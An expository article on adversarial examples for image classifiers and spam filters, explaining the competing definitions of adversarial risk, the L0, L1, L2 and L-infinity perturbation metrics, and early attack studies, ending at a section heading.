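# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks: how a change of prediction within a perturbation ball defines them

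## Classifiers, inputs and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that is very close to an ordinary input but gets a different, usually wrong, answer. In the standard example, a network labels a photograph correctly, but labels it as something else after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. After more than a decade of work on defences, networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision", as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

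The definition of an adversarial example depends mostly on how close the new input is to the original. A network should give different answers for a panda and a bus. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that a changed output may sound trivial if the new input does not resemble the old one. Anyone who claims that a network is vulnerable should therefore specify how close the two inputs are and which metric measures the distance.

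### Labelled regions in a cube

A classifier is a function h that assigns one label to every possible input. A network trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels even to an image of television static. The network computes a score for each label, and h(x) is the label with the highest score for input x. With only two labels, a single score is enough. For example, a malware detector might output "malicious" when the score is zero or more and "legitimate" when it is negative. In both cases, h divides the space of inputs into labelled regions, and the points where the label changes form the decision boundary.

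People also divide the input space into classes. The true label c(x) is the correct label for x, which for photographs usually means the one a person would give. Adversarial examples arise where the decision boundary of h passes very close to an ordinary image, but a person would see the same object in every image in that neighbourhood.

An image can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. Dividing each value by 255 makes the digit a point in the cube [0,1]^784. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their cube has 3,072 dimensions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528 dimensions. Recognisable images occupy very little of this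 space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of one class vary along only about 20 dimensions.

Many networks rescale the pixel values before the first layer, so a distance measured after rescaling differs from one measured before it. Careful experimenters therefore treat the rescaling as part of the classifier and report every distance in the original units from 0 to 1, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does.

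A metric d(x, x′) measures the distance between two inputs. The distance is zero when the inputs are identical and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third input never makes it shorter. The perturbation ball of radius r around x is the set of all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r. Its shape depends on the metric and need not be round. For images, only the part of the ball where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 counts. In the most common definition, an adversarial example for x is any x′ in the ball with h(x′) different from h(x).

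### Loss, gradient and adversarial training

Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Carrying the same calculation one step further back gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss would rise as each pixel got brighter. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

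At each step of adversarial training, a search looks through the ball around each training image for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause. The method has withstood determined attacks better than most defences, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that protection against one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust published models scored 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median model with standard training.

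### Spam filters came first

Attackers were evading classifiers before any of the work on images. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004 and object, with some justification, that many later papers treat 2014 as its beginning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set up a game between a spam filter and a spammer, who incurs a cost for each change to a message and earns something if the message gets through. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost change that turns "spam" into "legitimate", and sends the original if that change would cost more than it earns. In one test, each added word cost one unit and a delivered message earned twenty, which allowed up to twenty extra words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 before the words were added and all 481 afterwards.

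In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who doesn't know the filter and can learn about it only by sending test messages. Their attack needed a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the list of candidate words, but 761 in the worst case. They also noted that if the spammer has no preference among messages, the problem is trivial, because any message that passes the filter is optimal and the spammer already has one.

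The alterations could be very large. Lowd and Meek report in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that adding 150 words or fewer from a well-chosen list would get half of the blocked spam through, while lists of common English words mostly required more than 1,000. A recipient might well notice a thousand extra words at the end of an advertisement but could still buy the product.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) contrasts the early work, in which an attacker could change every character of an email, with the later literature, which would allow perhaps a few changes. This slightly overstates the difference, because Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek both looked for the change that would least damage the email's sales pitch, though they did not consider how visible the change was.

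Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) took a step towards images in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online four years later. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input and stopped at an explicit maximum distance from the original. In a demonstration on MNIST, they made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. The total change, summed over the 784 pixels, was capped at 5,000 grey levels, and one version of the attack produced a digit that looked like a blend of the two numerals. In their main experiment, on malicious PDF files, distance was the number of added keywords, and five to ten were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

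### The 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues had no spammer in mind. They wanted to know whether a network that does well on test images also behaves well right next to them, as one would expect if tiny changes cannot alter what a picture shows. For an image x and a chosen label l they posed the following problem (they write f and r where h and δ stand here):

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to h(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

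Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first condition is that the classifier gives the perturbed image the label l, and the second is that the perturbed image is still a possible image. A solution gives the image nearest to x that the classifier labels l. They remark that the task is non-trivial only if l differs from the label x already has. Otherwise the nearest image with that label is x itself, so the solution is δ = 0.

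The exact minimum is hard to find for a deep network, so they instead minimised λ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) inside the cube. Here the loss is small when the network favours l. They searched over the weight λ for a short change that still produces l. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a deep network has many dips, and the search can settle in one that is not the lowest. The distances they report are therefore upper limits on the distance from x to the nearest point that the network labels l.

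Even so, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The best-known cases come from AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs. When they altered 64 randomly chosen images, with an average distortion of 0.0065, AlexNet mislabelled the altered copies. It labelled every copy they display "ostrich". A second network, which recognised cars, stopped recognising them after similarly faint changes to the images.

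"Distortion" here means the root-mean-square change per coordinate, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where n is the number of coordinates. Multiplying it by √n gives the Euclidean length of the change. A distortion of 0.0065 is equivalent to less than two grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. In an image with 150,528 coordinates, a distortion of 0.0065 gives a Euclidean length of about 2.5.

For MNIST, they searched for a perturbation of each training image until a model misclassified every perturbed image. The table gives the average distortion this took and the errors that random Gaussian noise caused in the same models. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

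| Model | Error on unaltered training images | Average distortion for 0% accuracy | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
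| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was larger than the adversarial distortion for four of the six models, yet it left their error about the same. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. The networks therefore tolerate large changes in a random direction but only very small ones in a few particular directions, so testing a network with random noise reveals almost nothing about adversarial examples.

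Each figure in the distortion column is an average over separate searches, one per image. Some digits needed changes larger than the 0.058 average, so not every digit has an adversarial example within that radius. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay required the largest changes, 0.14 on average, but it mislabelled a fifth of the unaltered images, so a larger distortion does not mean a better classifier.

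Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples were specific to a single network. They split the MNIST training set in two and trained networks on each half. Images altered to fool one network caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different size trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, compared with about 2% on unaltered test images. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size caused under 3% errors. This suggests that networks partly share the sensitive directions, although at the smallest distances most of the effect is specific to the network the images were made to fool.

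They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form pockets of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set never contains them, yet dense "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every image. The comparison fits in that respect, but unlike the rationals, which fill no interval, adversarial examples fill whole regions. A network's scores vary continuously, so a wrong label with strictly the highest score at one point also has the highest score throughout some small region around it.

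They also tried a cruder measure of instability, an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. The limits for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which limits the stretch across all eight, is nearly 800,000. A small product would have guaranteed that no adversarial example lies nearby, but a large one doesn't show whether any do. They also made a first attempt at adversarial training, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. This brought a small MNIST network's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone, but only when they perturbed the outputs of the inner layers as well as the images.

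### The comparison, the metric and the radius

Every claim that a classifier is vulnerable depends on three choices: what the new label must differ from, how to measure distance, and how much distance to allow. Dalvi and colleagues compared a spam filter's output with the true label "spam", counted added words, and allowed up to twenty. Szegedy and colleagues required a particular new label, measured Euclidean distance, and set no maximum, instead reporting the smallest change they could find. The usual test today fixes all three choices in advance. For example, Salvatore and colleagues compare the prediction with the correct label of the original image, measure the largest change to any one coordinate, and allow up to 8/255. Under this test, a network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored 0%.

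## Choosing what the prediction is compared with

Researchers have compared the label of the changed input, h(x′), with three different labels. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted earlier work by which of these labels it used and named the resulting definitions.

| Definition | x′ in the ball around x is adversarial if | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
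| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the classifier's own label for the original |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the true label of the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the true label of the changed input |

The phrase "corrupted instance" comes from treating x′ as a damaged copy of x, from which the classifier should still recover the label of x. The error region is the set of inputs that h mislabels.

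Each definition gives its own adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example within radius r. If B_r(x) is the ball and ∃ means "there is", the formulas are:

Risk_PC(r) = Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B_r(x): h(x′) ≠ h(x)]

Risk_CI(r) = Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B_r(x): h(x′) ≠ c(x)]

Risk_ER(r) = Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B_r(x): h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

The other measure needs no fixed radius. For each input, take the smallest radius at which the ball reaches an adversarial example, then average over inputs. Under prediction change this average minimal distance is

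D_PC = E[inf{r : ∃ x′ ∈ B_r(x), h(x′) ≠ h(x)}]

and the other two versions differ only in the last condition. Diochnos and colleagues call this average the robustness of h.

At radius 0, the ball contains only x, so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate. The prediction-change risk, however, is zero for every classifier, however inaccurate.

Most current work on images uses the corrupted-instance definition, often without naming it. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) requires only that the new prediction differ from the true label of the original input. Some papers use more than one definition. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives the error-region formula in its introduction and a corrupted-instance loss in its formal definitions. *The Many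 Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that no definition of adversarial risk is universally accepted, and that the variety of definitions makes approaches hard to compare.

### When the definitions agree

If the classifier is right on the original input x, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance impose the same condition on x′. If the true label is constant in the ball, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region coincide. When both conditions hold, all three definitions give the same adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions roughly hold in practice, since good classifiers are usually right and small perturbations almost never change what an image shows.

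Suppose the classifier is wrong on the original, labelling a photograph of a cat "dog" and a slightly brighter copy "cat". Under the prediction-change definition, the brighter copy is an adversarial example even though its label is correct. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) ask whether the original should instead be considered adversarial relative to its correctly labelled neighbour. The case is simpler under the other two definitions, because the original is already a mistake at distance zero.

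The true label can also change inside the ball. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a handwritten 3 that a few strokes would turn into an 8. If the classifier predicts "8" for the altered digit, as a person would, the digit is adversarial under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If it still predicts "3", the digit is adversarial only under the error-region definition. So neither the corrupted-instance risk nor the error-region risk is always larger, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) also note in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*.

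### An official who wants ten documents

Diochnos and colleagues show how far apart the definitions' answers can be by comparing them on strings of random bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and distance is the number of bits flipped. The true label and the model's prediction are each an AND of some of the bits, which is 1 if all of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Let the truth c be the AND of the first three bits and the model h the AND of the first ten. Only these ten bits matter, so there are 1,024 equally likely cases. The model errs when the first three bits are all 1 and at least one of the other seven is 0, which happens in 127 cases, or 12.4%.

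Under prediction change, a string that the model labels 0 must become one that it labels 1, so every 0 among the ten bits must flip. Ten random bits contain five 0s on average. The string of ten 1s has no 0s, but flipping any one bit changes its label, which adds 1/1024 to the average. The average minimal distance is therefore 5 + 1/1024 ≈ 5.001 bits. At radius 2, the vulnerable strings are the string of ten 1s, the 10 strings with one 0 and the 45 with two, so the risk is 56/1024, or 5.5%.

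Diochnos and colleagues prove only bounds for the error region, but here we can calculate the average distance directly. To reach a mistake, an attacker must set the first three bits to 1, which takes 1.5 flips on average. If the other seven bits are all 1, which has probability 1/128, the attacker must also flip one of them to 0. The average minimal distance is therefore 1.5 + 1/128 ≈ 1.508 bits.

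The error-region risk at radius 2 splits in the same way. The last seven bits contain a 0 in 127 of their 128 patterns. In those cases, two flips are enough unless the first three bits are all 0, so 7 of the 8 patterns of those three bits are vulnerable. When the last seven bits are all 1, one flip must change one of them to 0, so the first three bits can contain at most one 0, which leaves 4 vulnerable patterns. The total is 7 × 127 + 4 = 893 of 1,024 cases, or 87.2%.

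Under the corrupted-instance definition, all 128 strings with true label 1 are vulnerable at radius 2, because the model is already wrong on 127 of them and a single flip makes it wrong on the last. A string with true label 0 is vulnerable if flipping at most two 0s makes all ten bits 1. Of the 56 strings with at most two 0s, 29 have no 0s among the first three bits and so have true label 1, which leaves 27 vulnerable strings with true label 0. The risk is (128 + 27)/1024 = 155/1024, or 15.1%. The average minimal distance is about 4.563 bits, because the strings with true label 1 now contribute almost nothing.

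The same counting at other radii gives these risks:

| Radius in bits | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 23.4% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 40.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap comes from mistakes the model makes by not changing its answer. Suppose the official rightly refuses an applicant who lacks one of the three required documents and several that are not required. The applicant then supplies the missing required document and should succeed, but the official refuses again. One flip has led to a mistake without changing the prediction. A model that behaves this way is very stable, so it looks robust when adversarial examples are defined by prediction change.

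At radius 2, the prediction-change risk (5.5%) is also lower than the model's ordinary error (12.4%), so an adversary with two flips seems to do less harm than no adversary. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) calls it counterintuitive for a definition to make adversarial risk lower than ordinary risk.

The gap can persist even when the model's error rate is tiny. Diochnos and colleagues ran a learning algorithm called Find-S on strings of 100 bits. It starts with the AND of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in a training example with true label 1. When the true label is an AND of 20 or more bits, fewer than one string in a million has label 1, so a sample of 7,232 almost never contains one and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The resulting models err on fewer than one string in 10,000. On average, the nearest adversarial example is about 50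 bit flips away under prediction change and corrupted instance. Under error region, the average is only about half the number of bits in the true AND, so roughly 10 flips when the true AND has 20 bits.

With a different algorithm, which never uses more than eight bits in this experiment, all three distances nearly coincided for the same truths. A low error rate therefore doesn't show whether the definitions agree. That depends on whether the true label changes within these distances and whether the model changes its answer at the same places.

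### A classifier that never errs

If the model is perfect, so that h = c everywhere, it has no error region. Its error-region risk is therefore zero at any radius, and its average minimal distance to an error is infinite. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions become identical, and under them the model can still have very high risk.

Gourdeau calculates the risk for a classifier that computes the AND of k bits perfectly. At radius 1, the vulnerable strings are the one with all 1s and the k strings with a single 0, so the risk is (k + 1)/2^k, or 50% for three bits. At radius 2, every three-bit string except 000 is vulnerable, so the risk is 87.5%.

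Under prediction change at radius 2, the perfect classifier has adversarial examples for 87.5% of inputs, while the flawed ten-bit model has them for 5.5%. Corrupted instance gives the same ranking, with 87.5% for the perfect classifier and 15.1% for the flawed model. Only error region ranks the perfect classifier as more robust, with 0% against 87.2%. By the other two measures, an official who demands seven unnecessary documents is more robust than one who follows the rules. Under prediction change, an official who refuses everyone would be more robust still.

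The parity function is a more extreme case. It outputs 1 if the number of 1s in some chosen group of bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Flipping any bit in the group changes the output. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that a classifier computing parity perfectly therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at radius 1, meaning that every input counts as vulnerable even though the classifier is always correct.

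In these examples, one or two flips change the true label of most inputs, whereas perturbations too small to see do not change the true label of a photograph. The examples count against proving general theorems about "vulnerability" from prediction change alone, but they are a much weaker objection to using prediction change on images at a small radius.

### Reasons to prefer each definition

A large practical advantage of defining adversarial examples by a change of prediction is that no true labels are needed. Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by running the model on x and x′ and comparing the predictions, even when the inputs are unlabelled, such as scans that no doctor has yet diagnosed. A proof that a ball contains no adversarial example is then a statement about h alone and requires no assumption about human judgement. Such a proof shows that the model's prediction is the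 same throughout the ball, but that prediction may be wrong.

Under the error-region definition, every adversarial example is a mistake on the input the model receives, which is usually what people fear when they call a model vulnerable. Diochnos and colleagues use it by default, partly for this reason and partly to bound how few bit flips can move most inputs into the error region (on the order of √n for strings of n bits). They also separate the definition of an adversarial example from the methods for finding one. When the true label c(x′) is unknown, it seems right to use prediction change or corrupted instance as an approximation and state what it assumes.

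Comparing the prediction with c(x′) is difficult because somebody has to know c(x′). A labelled test set gives the true label of each original image but not of any other point in the ball, and an attack may try thousands of altered images for each original. Gourdeau notes that a learner would need "membership queries", the ability to obtain the true label of any input it chooses. Theorists can assume that ability, but researchers experimenting on photographs would have to pay people to look at every altered image.

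The corrupted-instance definition suits benchmarks because it needs only the one true label they provide for each test input. Unlike the prediction-change definition, it doesn't rely on the model being right on the original input. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly throughout their ball, is 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk on the test set. Since each input lies in its own ball, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

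Comparing the prediction with the original input's label also works where no true labelling function exists, for instance where two annotators would label the same image differently. One then draws the input and its label y together and checks whether some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ y. For some tasks this is the right definition even if the true label seems to change. If rain smudges a 3 in a postcode so that it looks like an 8, the letter should still go to the address with the 3.

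Gourdeau and colleagues call the corrupted-instance definition "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region definition "exact-in-the-ball". To have no adversarial examples near x under the first definition, a classifier must output c(x) throughout the ball. Under the second, it must agree with c at every point in the ball. The name "constant-in-the-ball" is easy to misread as prediction change. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball has no adversarial examples under prediction change, but it fails the constant-in-the-ball test at x itself.

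### Counting only right answers that turn wrong

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object to penalising a classifier for following a real change of label, and they show altered images in which the true label arguably does change. Their stricter definition is a hybrid. A point x′ in the ball is adversarial only if

h(x) = c(x), c(x′) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x)

In words, the model was right, the right answer has stayed the same, and the model is now wrong. They take c from a "base classifier", which for images is human vision. They treat a mistake on x itself as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one.

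Their adversarial risk is accordingly an excess over the ordinary error. With 1{…} equal to 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, it is

E[max (1{h(x′) ≠ c(x)} − 1{h(x) ≠ c(x)})]

where the maximum runs over the x′ in the ball that have the same true label as x. The difference is 1 when the model goes from right to wrong, and 0 when it is wrong at both points.

For the official with ten documents, the hybrid risk is 1/1024, about 0.1%, at radius 1 and at every larger radius. If the model correctly answers 0, the only way to make it answer 1 is to set all ten bits to 1, and then the true label is also 1. If the model already wrongly answers 0, that is an ordinary error. The only input that counts is the string of ten 1s, where flipping one of the seven irrelevant bits makes a right answer wrong. At radius 2, the risk of this model is 0.1%, 5.5%, 15.1% or 87.2%, depending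 only on the definition.

Papers also define the hybrid differently. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but it counts a misclassified original as already having an adversarial perturbation of size zero. For the same model, that rule gives 128/1024, or 12.5%. Diochnos and colleagues describe the hybrid as requiring h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′). With two labels, this forces c(x) and c(x′) to be equal, but with more labels they can differ. For example, if a 3 is changed into an 8 and the model predicts "5", the prediction differs from both true labels.

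Suggala and colleagues use their definition to dispute the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Suppose that c is a Bayes optimal classifier, one that gives the likelier of two labels at every input, and that the learner may choose any function. They prove that any function minimising the ordinary error plus λ times the hybrid risk is also Bayes optimal, for every λ ≥ 0. The most accurate classifiers can thus be robust as well. Without the requirement that c(x′) = c(x), the result still holds if the true label almost never changes within the radius, but it can fail otherwise. On their account, the conflict therefore arises from balls in which the true label changes, because no classifier can both match the true label throughout such a ball and keep its prediction constant.

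The theorem concerns which classifiers exist, given unlimited choice of classifier and complete knowledge of the data. It doesn't show that training a network of limited size on limited data can produce one, so it is compatible with the accuracy losses researchers measure after adversarial training. Suggala and colleagues themselves argue that adversarial training is still necessary.

### One bad point or a share of the ball

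All of these definitions use the quantifier ∃, so a single bad point in the ball makes the input vulnerable. For example, a model might compute the AND of ten bits and receive an input with exactly two 0s. The ball of radius 2 around this input contains 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 strings, and the prediction changes on only one of them, the string of ten 1s. The input is therefore vulnerable at radius 2 under the prediction-change definition, even though a point drawn uniformly at random from the ball has the same prediction as the input with probability 55/56, or about 98.2%.

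Probabilistic robustness measures that share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, define it for an input x with true label y as

PR(x, r) = Pr[h(x + δ) = y]

where δ is a random perturbation of size at most r. For a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, the two kinds of measurement give nearly opposite results. It labelled 94.85% of the unaltered test images correctly, and its robust accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 0%. But on the images it had labelled correctly, uniform random perturbations of radius 0.03 left the label correct 97.64% of the time. Nearly every ball contains an adversarial example, and adversarial examples fill only a small part of nearly every ball.

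Which number matters depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker who can search the ball needs only one bad point and has no reason to sample at random, so the 97.64% share offers no protection. The share is more informative for sensor noise or small variations in lighting, which nobody chooses to cause an error, and one can estimate it by sampling.

Training can improve the share without removing the worst cases. In the same benchmark, a network trained on images with uniform noise reached 99.12% probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03, but its robust accuracy stayed at 0%. Adversarial training raised both, to 99.63% and 46.34%, but cut ordinary accuracy to 83.83%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) advocates robustness to most perturbations instead of all, partly to reduce this loss of accuracy and partly to save computation. In *Probabilistic Adversarial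 Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) keep the adversarial examples but give the least weight to those with the highest loss, so that a few extreme points don't dominate training.

The choice of comparison also matters when measuring the share of points in the perturbation ball that are adversarial, rather than checking a single point. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes probabilistic robustness both as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged and as the proportion of points that are not adversarial, where "adversarial" means that the prediction differs from the true label. The two descriptions match only for images that the model labels correctly before perturbation. *PRBench* avoids the problem by averaging over only those images.

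Probabilistic robustness also requires choices that the existential definitions don't. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) makes the distribution of perturbations an explicit part of the definition. This choice can change the result considerably. For the standard network in *PRBench*, the figure at radius 0.12 was 47.07% with uniform noise and 30.6% with Gaussian noise. Deciding whether a single input is robust also requires choosing the largest share of errors to accept. Mu and Lim object that this tolerance needs its own justification, and that no finite sample can establish with certainty that the true share lies below it, so a practical guarantee must also specify an acceptable chance of being wrong.

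## Choosing how distance is measured: L0, L2 and L-infinity

The metric determines which images lie in the ball that all of these definitions use. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, contains a black pixel. Turning that pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which puts the new image at a Euclidean (L2) distance of √3 ≈ 1.73 from the original. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.74. L0 counts the altered values, so the white pixel is at distance 3 and the overall shift at 3,072. L-infinity is the largest change to any one value, so the white pixel is at distance 1 and the overall shift at 0.031.

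### Formulas and shapes

Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation and d for the number of coordinates. Work on images mostly uses four distances:

L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of coordinates with δᵢ ≠ 0

L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

L1, L2 and L-infinity are p-norms, defined by ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1. L-infinity is the limit as p grows, because the largest change comes to dominate the sum.

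L0 is not a true norm. A norm must double when the vector doubles, but doubling every change leaves the number of changed coordinates the same. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) accordingly call L0 a "measure" in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. L0 still defines a metric, so the L0 ball is well defined. If x and z differ in a coordinate, y must differ from at least one of them in that coordinate, so the L0 distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

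A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, so anyone reporting an L0 distance should specify whether it counts pixels or coordinates. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts each changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values change.

In three dimensions, the L2 ball is a round ball, the L-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2r, and the L1 ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes through x. The L0 ball of radius 1 is three lines through x, one parallel to each axis, and the L0 ball of radius 2 is three planes through x. These lines and planes end only where pixel values reach 0 or 1. The L0 ball is also not convex. At radius 1, for example, if two images each differ from x in a different value, their midpoint differs from x in both values and so lies outside the ball.

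An L0 limit lets an attacker change a few values as much as the pixel range allows, as specks of dirt or dead sensor pixels would. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many. An L-infinity limit allows a slight change to every value at once, and leaving some values unchanged does not allow larger changes to the others.

### Converting one distance into another

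The largest square cannot exceed the sum of all d squares, and that sum cannot exceed d times the largest. Taking square roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

and a similar argument gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂. If only k coordinates change, √k can replace √d in both. Since no pixel value can change by more than 1, an image at L0 distance k is at most √k away in L2. No inequality runs the other way, because changing every value by a billionth already gives the largest possible L0 distance.

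A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. An L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.0314, therefore corresponds to an L2 distance between 0.0314, when only one value changes, and 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, when every value changes by 8/255. The maximum is possible for every image, because a value too close to 1 to rise by 8/255 can fall by 8/255 instead.

Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 often use an L2 radius of 0.5 or an L1 radius of 12. An L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of 127 grey levels in a single value or about 2.3 in every value. An L1 radius of 12 allows twelve values to go from one extreme to the other, or every value to change by about one grey level. Neither ball contains the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 or lies inside it.

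A proof about one ball covers another only when the other lies inside it. Proving that the L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains no adversarial example settles the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 as well. Proving the L-infinity ball clean settles only the L2 ball of radius 0.0314. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend a theory of L2 perturbations to L1 and L-infinity, at the cost of a factor of at most √d in the radius. That is correct, but the factor is 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so a converted guarantee can be too weak to use. (The paper's general inequality has the wrong sign in its exponent. For p ≤ q it should be ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) ‖δ‖_q.)

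### How far a linear classifier's boundary is

For a linear classifier, the minimal distance has an exact formula. The score is w·x + b, where w contains one weight per coordinate, and the sign of the score gives the label. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ, so to reach the decision boundary |w·δ| must equal |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

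For any w, some direction of δ makes the two sides equal. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also shows. ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖_p.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight | puts everything on the coordinate with the largest weight |
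| L2 | Euclidean length of w | changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight |
| L-infinity | sum of the absolute weights | changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight |

The formula ignores the limits 0 and 1 on pixel values. Those limits can only make the true distance larger.

L0 has no dual norm. If values could change without limit, altering one coordinate with a nonzero weight would always be enough to change the prediction. When pixel values must stay in range, changing coordinate i can move the score toward zero by at most |wᵢ| times the largest change the range allows in the required direction. The L0 distance is the number of these contributions, added from largest to smallest, needed to exceed the score's magnitude.

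A deep network isn't linear, but its score is often roughly linear near a given image, with the gradient in place of w. The formula then gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

### Many tiny changes that add up

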